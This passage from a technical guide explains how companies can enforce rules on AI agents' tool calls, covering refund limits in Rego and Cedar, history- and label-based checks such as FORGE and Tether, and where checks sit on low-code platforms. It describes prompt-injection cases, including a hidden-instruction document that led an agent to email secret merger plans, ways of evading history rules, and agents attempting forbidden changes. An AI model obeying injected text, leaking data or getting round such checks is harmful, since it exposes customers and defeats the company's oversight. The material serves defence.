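- Σ, the Greek capital sigma, is the current state: facts that hold when the call arrives, such as how much the shop has already refunded on the order.
- P is the policy in force, meaning the whole collection of rules.

Each rule has a test on the tool's name (qₙ), a test on the inputs (qₐ), a test on the state (qₛ) and an outcome. It applies to a call only if all three tests are true, where ∧ means "and":

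```
match = qₙ(name) ∧ qₐ(inputs) ∧ qₛ(Σ)
```

D doesn't receive the customer's message, so a persuasive email can change which call the agent proposes but not how the code evaluates that call.

The model still supplies the inputs, so a rule has to test the right ones. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a support agent may send a reply by itself if the call's "confidence" input is at least 0.9. An attacker who has misled the model can get it to write 0.95. The refund amount is safer to test because the payment system pays exactly that amount, so understating it only makes the refund smaller. An input called "manager_approved" would be as weak as the confidence score, so approval has to come from a record that the agent can't write to.

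*Agentao* describes a design and reports no measurements, so it is useful here for its definitions rather than as evidence that such checks work.

### Settling what the refund rule means

Before anyone writes code, finance has to settle some questions that the one-line rule leaves open.

The rule must name the tool exactly, and it must cover every other tool that can return money, such as one that issues store credit. The documentation for AgentCore, a service for running agents from Amazon's cloud company AWS, spells the name of a sample refund tool in two ways. *Understanding Cedar policies* puts two underscores in the middle of the name, while *Schema constraints* puts three. Cedar, the policy language in these examples, can compare rules with a schema, a list of valid names and fields. Cedar's documentation warns that without this comparison, a misspelled rule has no effect, so a misspelled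 prohibition would block nothing.

The amount needs a unit and a currency. An input of 180 could mean dollars or cents, and a refund of 90 British pounds may be worth more than $100. Whole cents are the simplest unit because they avoid fractions, which are handled differently from one policy language to another. According to AWS's *Limitations*, for example, Cedar has no floating-point numbers, the usual way computers store fractions, and its substitute allows four decimal places. The retailer can deny refunds in currencies other than dollars until finance sets a limit for each.

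"Above $100" means that a refund of exactly $100 needs no approval, so the code must test for more than 100. This is easy to get wrong. The AWS page with the two underscores states a limit of "$500 or less", but its code tests for less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

If the amount is missing, the rule should deny the call. Without an amount, a payment tool might refund the whole order, and a manager can't sensibly approve an unknown sum. The agent can fill in the amount and try again.

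An agent could also split a $180 refund into two of $90, perhaps because a customer asked it to. The rule can prevent this by testing the total refunded on the order instead of each refund. The total should leave out refunds a person has approved, or a later $5 correction would need approval too. It should include refunds still in progress, because two calls that arrive together could otherwise both be checked against a total of zero. The payment system has to supply the total, since the agent could get it wrong. Finance may also want a total per customer to catch refunds spread over several orders.

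In plain pseudocode, the rule is now:

```
When an agent calls issue_refund:
    If the currency is not US dollars, deny.
    If the amount is missing or not a positive number, deny.
    Add the amount to the unapproved refunds on this order.
    If the total is more than 10,000 cents, ask a person.
    Otherwise, allow.
```

### The refund rule in Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that evaluates rules for other software. The same rule in Rego looks like this:

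```rego
package agent_policy
import rego.v1

default decision := "deny"

valid_refund if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.args.currency == "USD"
    is_number(input.args.amount_cents)
    input.args.amount_cents > 0
}

total := input.args.amount_cents + input.state.unapproved_cents

decision := "allow" if {
    valid_refund
    total <= 10000
}

decision := "ask" if {
    valid_refund
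    total > 10000
}
```

The first line names the rule collection, and the second selects the language version. The `default` line sets the answer to "deny" unless a later rule gives a different one. According to Open Policy Agent's documentation, without this line a missing field can leave the result undefined, and the software requesting the decision would have no clear answer to act on.

The `valid_refund` block is true only if all four lines inside the braces are true. They check the tool's name, the currency, and that the amount is a number greater than zero. The `input` object contains everything the enforcement point sends for a decision. `input.args` holds the arguments the model proposed, and `input.state` holds facts from the payment system.

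The `total` line adds the proposed amount to the unapproved refunds already on the order. The last two blocks compare that total with 10,000 cents and return "allow" or "ask". A Rego rule can return any value, but Cedar returns only Allow or Deny, so a company using Cedar would need other software to turn some refusals into requests for approval.

| Proposed refund | Unapproved refunds already on the order | Result |
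|---|---|---|
| $80 | None | Allow |
| $100 | None | Allow |
| $180 | None | Ask |
| $90 | $90 | Ask |
| No amount | None | Deny |
| €80 | None | Deny |
| $80 | The payment system doesn't answer | Deny |

Few makers could write this themselves, and some products offer to do it for them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a feature that turns a plain-English rule into Cedar. AWS warns that the English must be clear and unambiguous, so someone still has to decide the boundary and the currency first.

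Rules written by a model can miss dangerous actions. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One of their examples makes an agent ask before it transfers $100 to anyone who isn't a verified family member. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules to stop a household robot from acting dangerously. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed about 29% of the dangerous ones. People make mistakes too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), reviewing another rule system, calls writing policies by hand error-prone. Whether a person or a model drafts the rule, a finance manager who can't read Rego can still check a table like the one above.

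### When no rule matches

Default deny blocks a call unless a rule allows it, while default allow lets it through unless a rule stops it. Cedar uses default deny. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and tested Progent, which also uses default deny and checks an agent's tool calls against rules about tool names and inputs. Jin and colleagues call their procedure conservative, but its last step allows a call that no rule covers unless the tool itself requires confirmation.

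If someone forgets a rule under default allow, the forbidden action goes through and probably nobody notices. Under default deny, the agent stops working and its maker complains, so the administrator at least learns what is missing. But default deny also requires someone to write a rule for every harmless tool. The Rego code above would block the support agent's order lookup until someone added a rule to allow it. Writing these rules is worthwhile for the retailer's high-risk agents. For the handbook agent, which can only reply to staff, default allow does little harm.

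How a rule behaves with missing data also depends on whether it permits or forbids. Suppose an administrator writes two Cedar rules, one permitting every call and one forbidding refunds above $100. If a call arrives without an amount, the second rule produces an error. Cedar skips rules that produce errors, so the first rule applies and the refund goes ahead. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because otherwise one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could block every request. Cedar reports the error, so the software that asked for the decision can still refuse the call.

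It is safer to permit refunds of $100 or less and let default deny block the rest. An administrator who needs a prohibition can have the rule first check whether the field exists, as the blog One Cloud Please shows with a different example. AgentCore's schema lists each tool's inputs and their types, so AgentCore catches some of these mistakes when the administrator saves the rule.

### Letting makers tighten a central rule but not loosen it

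Department heads and agent makers will also want their own rules. Suppose the head of the lighting department wants approval for refunds above $75, and the maker of an experimental agent wants to cap its refunds at $150. The retailer should accept both rules because they are stricter than the central rule, but it should reject a maker's rule that allows refunds up to $500.

The simplest method is to evaluate all the rules and take the strictest answer, counting "deny" as stricter than "ask" and "ask" as stricter than "allow":

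```
decision = strictest(organisation, department, maker)
```

| Refund | Organisation: ask above $100 | Department: ask above $75 | Maker: deny above $150 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| $90 | Allow | Ask | Allow | Ask |
| $120 | Ask | Ask | Allow | Ask |
| $180 | Ask | Ask | Deny | Deny |

If the department or the maker has no rule about a call, the comparison leaves it out, but the organisation's rules must produce a decision for every call. Any rule the department or maker adds can then only make the decision stricter. If the furniture department has good reason to refund up to $300 without approval, finance has to write that exception into the central rule.

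Many products rank rules by priority instead, which can give a different result. Progent lets an organisation, an agent's developers and its users each contribute a layer of rules. Shi and colleagues say that a lower layer can't weaken a higher one. This is true of prohibitions, but their procedure checks the lower layer only if no rule in the higher one matches. If the organisation explicitly allows refunds up to $100, the department's $75 limit never takes effect. In a system like this, the central layer should contain only prohibitions, and the rules that allow calls should go in the lower layers.

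Cerbos, another policy engine, evaluates rules about a particular user or agent first and treats an explicit allow or deny as final, so a maker who could write such a rule could loosen the central rule. Cerbos's role policies are better for makers to write because they can inherit another role's permissions and narrow them.

A company can also check a maker's rule before it takes effect. Progent includes a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If the central limit is $100 and a maker sets a limit of $500, the solver would find such a call, for example a refund of $101. If the maker sets a limit of $50, it would find none, so the new rule only tightens the old one. Progent runs this comparison when a model proposes changing an agent's permissions in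 the middle of a task. It automatically applies changes that only tighten the rules and requires approval for the rest, which made up 6% of the changes in its tests.

### Whether blocking makes agents less useful

Makers may object that an agent whose actions are often refused will finish less of its work, and there is some evidence for this. In Wang and colleagues' tests, rules stopped the household robot from carrying out any of the dangerous instructions, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

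Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found the opposite effect. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent gets the airline's policy as a written document and tools that carry out any correctly formatted request, even one the policy forbids. The benchmark scores each attempt by the final contents of the booking database. Without checks, 78% of the failures they observed were silent, meaning the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

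Each of the four checks is a short Python function that reads the proposed call and the current database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The agent can use that reason to plan again. The checks don't use a language model. If a check crashes, the call goes ahead.

The main test used gpt-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, with five attempts at each of 50 tasks. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts for 26% of tasks, up from 8%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a check blocked something. The small improvement on the other 24 could be due to chance.

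The more capable gpt-5.2 also tried to make forbidden changes, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same checks. Reddy and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because they didn't repeat the experiment and the true gain could be close to zero.

A check of this kind is strongest when it reads the record instead of relying on what the customer says. In one task, the simulated customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them, because the cancellation check reads the booking itself. Likewise, a customer's lie about what she paid for a lamp won't affect the decision if the rule looks up the order.

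The checks varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change.

| Check | What it blocks | Blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken rule out | 161 | 161 |
| Read before writing | Changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 70 |
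| Baggage | Wrongly priced free bags, or removal of bags | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42, so the makers' objection is valid for a badly written rule. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to the cancellation check. Their evidence is mixed. Removing that check from a set of five lowered success by only 2 percentage points, though removing any of the other four raised it slightly.

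Even a correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. On one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. With gpt-5.2, the agent did worse than before on three tasks where checks blocked calls. The checks also didn't help in the benchmark's retail part, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests. Successes there fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 attempts. That difference could be chance, although a bug in one check did block corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. On a different benchmark, a check blocked nothing in 200 tasks because the agents were making other kinds of mistakes.

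The benchmark counts a forbidden cancellation as a failure even if it pleases the customer, which helps explain why blocking raised the score. A company that has to enforce its own policy should count it the same way. The study has other weaknesses. Its positive result comes from one simulated airline, the authors wrote the checks from the same policy that the tasks tested, and they didn't try stronger instructions as an alternative.

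Tests of Progent had broadly similar results. On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, it cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Together, these results suggest that accurate rules do little to reduce the useful work agents complete, and can even increase it when the tools would otherwise accept anything. The retailer's refund rule is most worth adding if the payment system pays any correctly formatted refund.

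### What the call doesn't contain

The records rule is harder to decide this way. An email call contains a recipient, a subject, a body and perhaps an attachment. Code can tell whether the recipient's address is outside the company, but blocking every such email would stop the support agent from writing to customers. Code can also search the body for customer numbers or long lists of addresses.

Suppose the agent emails an advertising agency, "Our three biggest buyers are all hotels in Leeds." The sentence contains no name, number or address that a search would find. If the agent took it from a published press release, the email is harmless. If the agent worked it out from the customer database, the email may break the rule, yet the two calls are identical. To tell them apart, the check needs access to what the agent read before writing. AgentCore's ordinary rules normally receive only the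 inputs of the current call, although AWS also offers "temporal" policies that can refer to earlier ones.

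## Writing a rule that depends on what the agent did before

The retailer lets its support agent read customer records and email suppliers, but it forbids the agent from including anything from a record in those emails. As with the email about the hotels in Leeds, a rule can't detect this by checking only the call that sends the email.

Single-call rules could still prevent the leak by banning all outside email, or by blocking every agent that has an email tool from the customer database. But the support agent needs both email and the database to handle a complaint.

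A more precise check can keep a history of the agent's steps and test the proposed email against it, or label the data from customer records and track where it goes.

### Testing the whole sequence of steps

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal account of rules that use an agent's history. The agent's path is the list of steps it has taken on a task, each with a type, an input and an output. A step can be a call to the language model, a call to a tool, or a handover to another agent. A policy is then a function:

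```
π(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

Like the decision function for single calls, it takes four inputs, but one of them is now the path:

- A is the agent, including its registered owner, purpose and risk level.
- Pᵢ is the path so far, (s₁, …, sᵢ).
- s* is the step the agent proposes next. It has a type and an input but no output yet.
- Σ holds facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read restricted data.

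The result is the probability that s* would break the policy. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce a decision. Ordinary permissions are a special case that uses only A and the type of s*, for example to decide whether an agent may send email at all.

For the records rule, the function can return 1 if s* is an email to an outside address and an earlier step read a customer record, and 0 otherwise. Kaptein and colleagues also describe a graded version, which divides the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read by the top of the scale. If customer records are at level 3 of 4, every outside email after the agent reads one scores 0.75, and the retailer could require a person's approval for anything above 0.5.

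For most rules, the check can keep a few running values, such as whether the agent has read a customer record, and update them after each step instead of rereading the whole path.

The record of an approval needs more detail than a yes or no. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' example rules, an outside action may proceed if a human approval appears anywhere earlier in the path. If the retailer copied this rule, a manager's approval of one harmless email would also allow the next one. The history should store the recipient and text that the manager approved, and the rule should accept the approval only for that email.

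When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results:

```
v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)
```

If the policies are independent, v is the probability that the step breaks at least one of them. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a v of about 0.65, so the check might block a step that no single policy would block. The organisation then sets a risk budget, which is the expected number of violations it will tolerate, and tries to get as much useful work done as possible within that budget.

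Such a budget means little unless about 70% of the steps that score 0.7 are violations. Kaptein and colleagues say there isn't yet enough labelled data to establish this, and they report no experiments. Two of them work for Kyvvu, which sells an engine of this kind. The engine's scores currently express severity rather than probability. A clear prohibition like the records rule needs only scores of 0 and 1.

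### Labelling the data

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, a program that tracks which earlier events may have influenced an action. It stores messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph, with a link from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates the company's rules against this graph. The rules are written in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases.

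In this style, the records rule takes three lines:

```
HasRecord(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
HasRecord(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasRecord(f).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasRecord(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line labels any event that returns a customer record. The second passes the label to an event `e` that depends on a labelled event `f`. Because this line refers to itself, the label can pass through any number of steps. The last line blocks a labelled action that sends something outside the company.

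Palumbo and colleagues give a narrower example. Their rule blocks an email to an outside address only if the email depends on both sensitive data and untrusted input, such as a vendor's document, so it defends against prompt injection. The records rule can't require untrusted input, because a leak breaks the rule even if an employee asked for the email in good faith.

FORGE cannot determine which parts of a conversation the model used, so it treats everything the model writes as dependent on every message in its context. This can cause false alarms, but it avoids missing a real dependency, which could hide a leak.

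### The records rule on a five-step trace

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to get a new switch for a customer's broken lamp.

| Step | What happens | Has the agent read a customer record? | Does the result carry the record label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee gives the order number and asks for a new switch | No | No |
| 2 | The agent finds the supplier and part number in the catalogue | No | No |
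| 3 | The agent reads the customer's record | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | The model writes an email asking the supplier to post the switch to the customer's home address | Yes | Yes, from step 3 |
| 5 | The agent proposes to send the email | Yes, so deny | Yes, so deny |

The history check needs only the third column. At step 5, it blocks the email to an outside address because a customer record appears earlier in the history. The label check starts from the email and follows the links back through step 4 to the record. Within one conversation, the two checks usually agree, because FORGE treats the model's text as depending on everything the model has read.

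They can disagree when data moves without passing through the model. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels the files a coding agent works with. In one example, the agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. The agent can still upload another report that it copied from a public template.

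A history rule can't easily do the same. If it forbids uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, it also blocks the copy of the template. If it looks for a copy from the inventory straight to the uploaded file, the agent can get round it by copying through a temporary file. With m kinds of action that can copy data, Sistla and colleagues calculate that covering chains of up to k copies takes this many patterns:

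```
m + m² + … + mᵏ
```

Dogwood, an extension of Cedar from AWS, adds conditions about past events. Sistla and colleagues criticize it because covering three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies already takes 120 patterns, none of which catches a chain of five copies. They also say that it looks back at most 24 hours by default.

### A harmless email blocked and a leak missed

Suppose that at step 4 the model instead writes "Do you have this switch in stock?" followed by the part number. The email contains nothing from the customer's record, but both checks block it because the record was already in the model's context. Both would have allowed the same question before step 3, so a maker can avoid this false alarm by having the agent contact the supplier before it opens the record.

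Reordering doesn't help with emails to the customer herself. Her refund confirmation depends on her own record, so the three-line rule would block it. The label therefore has to identify the customer. In the version below, `Carries(e, c)` means that event `e` may contain data about customer `c`:

```
Carries(e, c) :- RecordRead(e, c).
Carries(e, c) :- DependsOn(e, f), Carries(f, c).
Deny(a) :- ExternalEmail(a, to), Carries(a, c), not AddressOf(to, c).
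```

The last line blocks an email if it may contain data about anyone other than the recipient. The agent can now confirm the refund, unless it has also read another customer's record in the same conversation. `AddressOf` should use the address on file before the conversation began. Otherwise an attacker could persuade the agent to change the address, then ask for the record.

Both checks can also miss a leak. Suppose the agent reads several customer records and adds a note to a shared planning document: "A hotel in Leeds has returned six lamps this month." The document system stores the text without its label. The next day, in a new conversation, the agent reads the document and emails the sentence to a supplier. The agent hasn't read a customer record in this conversation, and a search for names or customer numbers finds nothing, so the email goes out.

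A tracker that recognised record data by comparing text could have lost the label when the model reworded the data. FORGE's links keep the label through the rewording, but only as far as the recorded events go. To keep the label beyond that point, the document system has to store it with the note and return it whenever an agent reads the note. If the system can't do this, the retailer can stop agents from writing to shared documents after they have read a customer record.

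### When the data passes to another agent

Suppose the retailer's record-reading agent passes a summary to its emailing agent. If each agent has its own history, neither history contains both the record and the email. FORGE puts both agents' events in the same graph, so the label passes from the record to the first agent's message, then to the second agent's message and its email, and the three-line rule works without changes.

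Kaptein and colleagues use the shared facts in Σ for this. They say that when one agent hands part of a task to another, the first agent's history should at least receive the highest sensitivity level the second one reached. They leave open what else should pass between the agents. Kyvvu's engine updates its shared facts with a delay, so it may miss a violation when many agents act at once. FORGE waits to decide until its graph includes everything the proposed action depends on.

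Labels should pass from agent to agent, but an approval given to one agent usually shouldn't apply to another. In FORGE, a rule can use the `DependsSameAgent` condition to accept an approval only from the same agent's current session. Without it, approval for one agent to contact a supplier might also cover another agent that has just read the customer database.

Palumbo and colleagues also tried rules that span several agents on OpenClaw, a personal assistant. They split one assistant into four agents with separate memories and allowed questions along only four of the 12 possible routes between them. The client-facing agent could receive details of an unreleased product only after a vice president's approval appeared in the graph. Another rule used a language model to check whether a reply gave away private reasons for someone's absence. This kind of check can recognise a paraphrase, but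 they warn that clever wording may still get past it.

### What the experiments found

Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE. Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents through Tether.

| Experiment | Violations without and with the check | Ordinary tasks completed without and with the check | Average time without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE: document with hidden instructions | 5 of 5 attacks; 0 of 5 | 5 of 5; 5 of 5 | 5.3 s; 11.1 s |
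| FORGE: airline customer service | Not compared; FORGE blocked 93 calls | 74.7%; 81.5% | 67.1 s; 70.7 s |
| FORGE: retail customer service | Not compared; FORGE blocked 153 calls | 86.3%; 87.4% | 63.8 s; 63.6 s |
| FORGE: several agents researching drug safety | 40 unapproved data requests; none | 15 of 15; 15 of 15 | 59.4 s; 67.3 s |
| FORGE: AgentDojo | 14.1% of attacks; 0.9% | 83.7%; 62.5% | 5.9 s; 7.7 s |
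| Tether: coding agents | 344 recorded attacks; all blocked | Not measured; Tether blocked 4.7% of harmless runs | Not reported |

In the hidden-instructions test, which is closest to the records rule, a document told the agent to email secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent, running on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, was instructed not to leak data but sent the plans in all five attempts. With FORGE's label rule, it sent them in none, which shows the mechanism working, though five attempts are few.

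The customer-service tests used τ²-bench, where many of the rules depend on earlier steps. For example, one rule blocks a cancellation if the booking the agent looked up doesn't qualify. In the airline part, the gain came from the task-model pairs where FORGE blocked at least one call. Success in those pairs rose from 38.6% to 69.7% and stayed at 84.8% in the rest. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, a gain broadly similar to what Reddy and colleagues got from single-call checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse with FORGE.

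The drug-safety agents had to get approval before requesting data from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and each new session needed its own approval. The FDA data is public, so the unapproved requests were harmless in themselves. But the test shows that agents can recover from a refusal, since every trial still produced the right answer.

FORGE reduced the tasks completed on AgentDojo by about 21 percentage points, where both columns also include a defence that keeps repeating the user's request to the model. The size of the reduction depended heavily on how precisely the rules tracked data. Under a stricter policy, which blocked any consequential call once the agent had read untrusted content, the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks and 0.6% of attacks got through. FORGE's own policy checked whether the destination of an action came from the user or another trusted source.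 It allowed the agent to complete almost twice as many tasks and stopped nearly as many attacks. These results are much less favourable than Progent's, in which single-call rules reduced task completion only slightly. The two studies started from different attack rates, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a company shouldn't assume that history-based rules will leave task completion unchanged.

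Some of the successful attacks on AgentDojo worked through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE didn't check in this test. The retailer's support agent replies to outsiders, so the records rule has to cover its replies as well as its email tool.

In the airline test, FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond. Agents lost more time retrying after a refusal. Sistla and colleagues say tracing slowed Tether's experiments, but they give no figure.

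Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace every action. It doesn't yet track data through queries to a database, where a retailer would probably keep its customer records. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy using benchmark runs, so it may work less well against new attacks. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 17 involved commands such as a search across all files. Tether treated every secret file the search opened as used by the agent, which is the same mistake as blocking the stock enquiry. A model judge given the same policy caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

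None of these experiments used a low-code platform. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to research agents and to developer frameworks such as LangChain. They also demonstrated it on OpenClaw and on Copilot Chat in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Copilot Chat is a different product from Copilot Studio. Tether works with agents that run commands on Linux. Kaptein and colleagues say that Kyvvu's engine connects to Copilot Studio agents, but they give no measurements.

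### What a hosted platform has to supply

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the check before it takes effect and the recorded events and links are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues could meet these conditions because they added code to the software that ran the agents. On a hosted platform, the vendor runs that software, and the customer sees only what the vendor chooses to send.

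The check first needs a complete history. If the platform reports tool calls but leaves out searches of the agent's knowledge sources, an agent could find customer data in a spreadsheet without triggering the rule. Copilot Studio sends some of the history with each call it submits for checking, while other platforms may provide logs only after the agent has acted. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a company with only these logs can detect violations but can't prevent them.

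The check also needs typed tools, whose inputs and outputs have known meanings. If an email tool has a recipient field, code can test whether the address is outside the company. With a general web-request tool, the recipient may be anywhere in a block of text, and the result may contain a customer record that isn't labeled as one. Someone also has to mark which tools return customer records, including tools that makers add later.

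Agents that work together need a common identifier for the task. If an agent in Copilot Studio passes a summary to one in Agentforce, each platform may assign its own conversation number. An Entra identity shows which agent sent an email, but it doesn't link the email to the record that the other agent read. The first platform has to pass an identifier along with the summary, and the second has to include that identifier in the data it sends to the policy check. The link is still lost if an employee copies the summary from one chat window to another.

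If the platform can't supply all this, the retailer can make the records rule depend less on history. It could give the agent a stock-enquiry tool that accepts only a part number and a quantity, and have a fixed flow put them into a standard email to the supplier. A single-call rule can check the part number against the catalogue, and the agent has no free-text field where it could put a customer's details. The agent can then send routine enquiries even after reading a customer record, and the retailer can require a person's approval for any other email to a supplier.

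## Choosing where the check sits

A company that rents a low-code platform has to either use the controls its vendor offers or check a request after it leaves the platform. The choice determines which facts a rule can use. The refund rule depends on an amount and the records rule depends on what the agent has read, but some enforcement points receive neither piece of information.

### Seven places to put a check

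In this table, the receiving system is the payment system, mail server or database that carries out the agent's request.

| Enforcement point | Information it gets | What it can do | Who sets it up | Which agents it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform settings | The connectors, triggers and channels an agent uses | Block any of them, or a combination of connectors | The platform's administrator | Agents in the chosen environments of one platform |
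| Text filters | The user's words, the documents the agent reads, its replies | Block or alter text | The vendor, and in some products the administrator or maker | Agents on platforms that include the filter |
| Webhook before a tool call | The proposed tool and its inputs, with some of the conversation | Block the call | The platform's administrator and whoever runs the checking service | Agents on platforms that offer a webhook; in Copilot Studio, only generative agents |
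| Gateway | The agent, the user, the tool and its inputs | Block, alter or hold the call | The team that runs the gateway and reroutes the tools | Agents on any platform, for tools that go through the gateway |
| Permissions of the agent's identity | Which agent is asking, and for what access | Block a system or a kind of operation | The identity administrator | Agents with their own identity, on systems that check it |
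| Network filter | The destination, and sometimes the file | Block the connection or transfer | The network and platform administrators | Agents whose traffic the platform forwards |
| Receiving system | The account, the request and the system's own records | Refuse the request, or hold it if the system has an approval step | The system's owner | Every agent that calls the system |

Platform settings are the easiest place to start, but they do little until an administrator configures them. Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities* warns that every connector is available to every maker by default. A data policy can block connectors or sort them into groups, and Microsoft says that connectors in different groups can't share data. If the retailer puts its customer database in one group and email in another, no agent under that policy can combine them. This enforces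 the records rule, but it also stops agents from emailing a record to a colleague, so it suits agents that never need both connectors. Makers need a warning before a new policy takes effect, because existing agents that break it fail when published or while running. A data policy can't enforce the refund rule, because it doesn't check amounts.

Text filters check words rather than actions. Copilot Studio, for example, has built-in filters that block some prompt injection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that even a perfect filter would only detect hostile text, not whether anyone had authorised the action. They also argue that missing a few per cent of attacks may be tolerable when the result is a bad answer, but not when it is an irreversible payment. Filters are more useful on the agent's replies. *If Agents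 Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a check at the tool boundary, but acknowledges that the check can't control what the agent writes in its final answer.

With a webhook, the platform sends each proposed tool call to an outside service before running it. The company can write its own rules about the inputs without rerouting any tools. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio skips this check for classic agents, which follow a script. The approval step for these agents therefore has to be in the script.

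A gateway can get similar information from several platforms. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway for agents that an organisation runs itself. It sends details of the agent, user, tool, inputs and session to a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent. If a call needs a person's approval, the gateway in *Mandato* (2026) holds it and shows the reviewer the clause that caused the hold.

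In *Mandato*, the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway, so agents can't bypass it. On a low-code platform, a ready-made payment connector usually signs in to the payment system directly. The retailer would have to replace it with a connector to the gateway, then block the original in the platform's settings.

Permissions attached to the agent's identity are broader than either of the retailer's rules. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that permission properly and would still deliver the summary to Bob, because it never received the limit on the recipient.

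Network filters usually have even less information about the action. Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access, the Secure Web and AI Gateway for agents* describes a preview feature that filters Copilot Studio agents' traffic by website category, web address, known threats and file transfers. The feature covers the Outlook connector, but an email to a colleague and one to a stranger both go first to Microsoft's mail service, so a rule based on destination can't block one and allow the other. The feature is better suited to stopping an agent from contacting an unapproved website.

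Setting up this filter takes two administrators, one for Power Platform and one for the network service. They can switch it on for one environment at a time, but the filtering policy applies to the whole company, so the retailer can't make it stricter for high-risk agents alone. The filter covers only some connectors, and someone has to edit and save each existing custom connector before its traffic passes through the filter. Microsoft warns that if nobody links a policy to the company's baseline profile, the service logs agent traffic without blocking it. A blocked agent currently gets a generic web error, which its maker could easily mistake for a fault.

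Entra Diff's *Configure Global Secure Access MCP firewall to secure Model Context Protocol traffic* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's description of another preview, which applies policy to MCP traffic between agents and remote tool servers. The preview is therefore more like a gateway, but it doesn't cover tools that use other connections.

### Wide coverage or detailed information

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how much of an agent's activity different controls check. They identified 15 kinds of path by which an agent can act and eight ways of arranging controls, then worked out which arrangement should check which path. To test this, they ran the same 15 actions under each arrangement and compared the control's own records with those of a separate monitor in the operating system.

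The results matched the predictions for the actions tested. A control checked only the actions that passed through the point where it was placed. Other actions took effect without a policy decision unless something else blocked them. Most of the products classified use arrangements with narrow coverage.

Controls that covered many kinds of path rarely received detailed information. A control in the operating system could in principle check at least 13 of the 15 kinds, but it receives facts such as file names and network addresses and can't link an action to a particular tool or conversation. The simplest gateway arrangement receives the full content of each request but is certain to check only one kind of path. Adding a gateway to checks already built into the agent software provided more information about some actions but didn't increase the number of actions checked.

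A control can also check fewer actions than its position allows. The operating-system control that Toyoda and colleagues tested checked seven of the 15 actions and missed every tool call, because it didn't monitor all the events it could have. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 kinds of path, so the predictions for the other 11 are untested. An action counted as checked if the control had the chance to decide, even if it decided wrongly.

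Toyoda and colleagues ran the agents on their own servers, not on a hosted low-code platform. A Copilot Studio customer can't install a control in the operating system of Microsoft's servers, and a low-code agent may have fewer ways to act than one that runs programs. The proportions therefore don't carry over, but the general result should, since no control can evaluate a request it never receives. For each high-risk agent, the retailer can record which check each tool in its registry passes through. If a tool passes through none, the retailer should reroute or remove it.

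### One gateway or a check in each platform

A central gateway gives the retailer one log and a single copy of each rule to keep up to date. *Mandato* adds that agents and tools only need a new address to connect to, and that the log is complete for all calls that go through the gateway.

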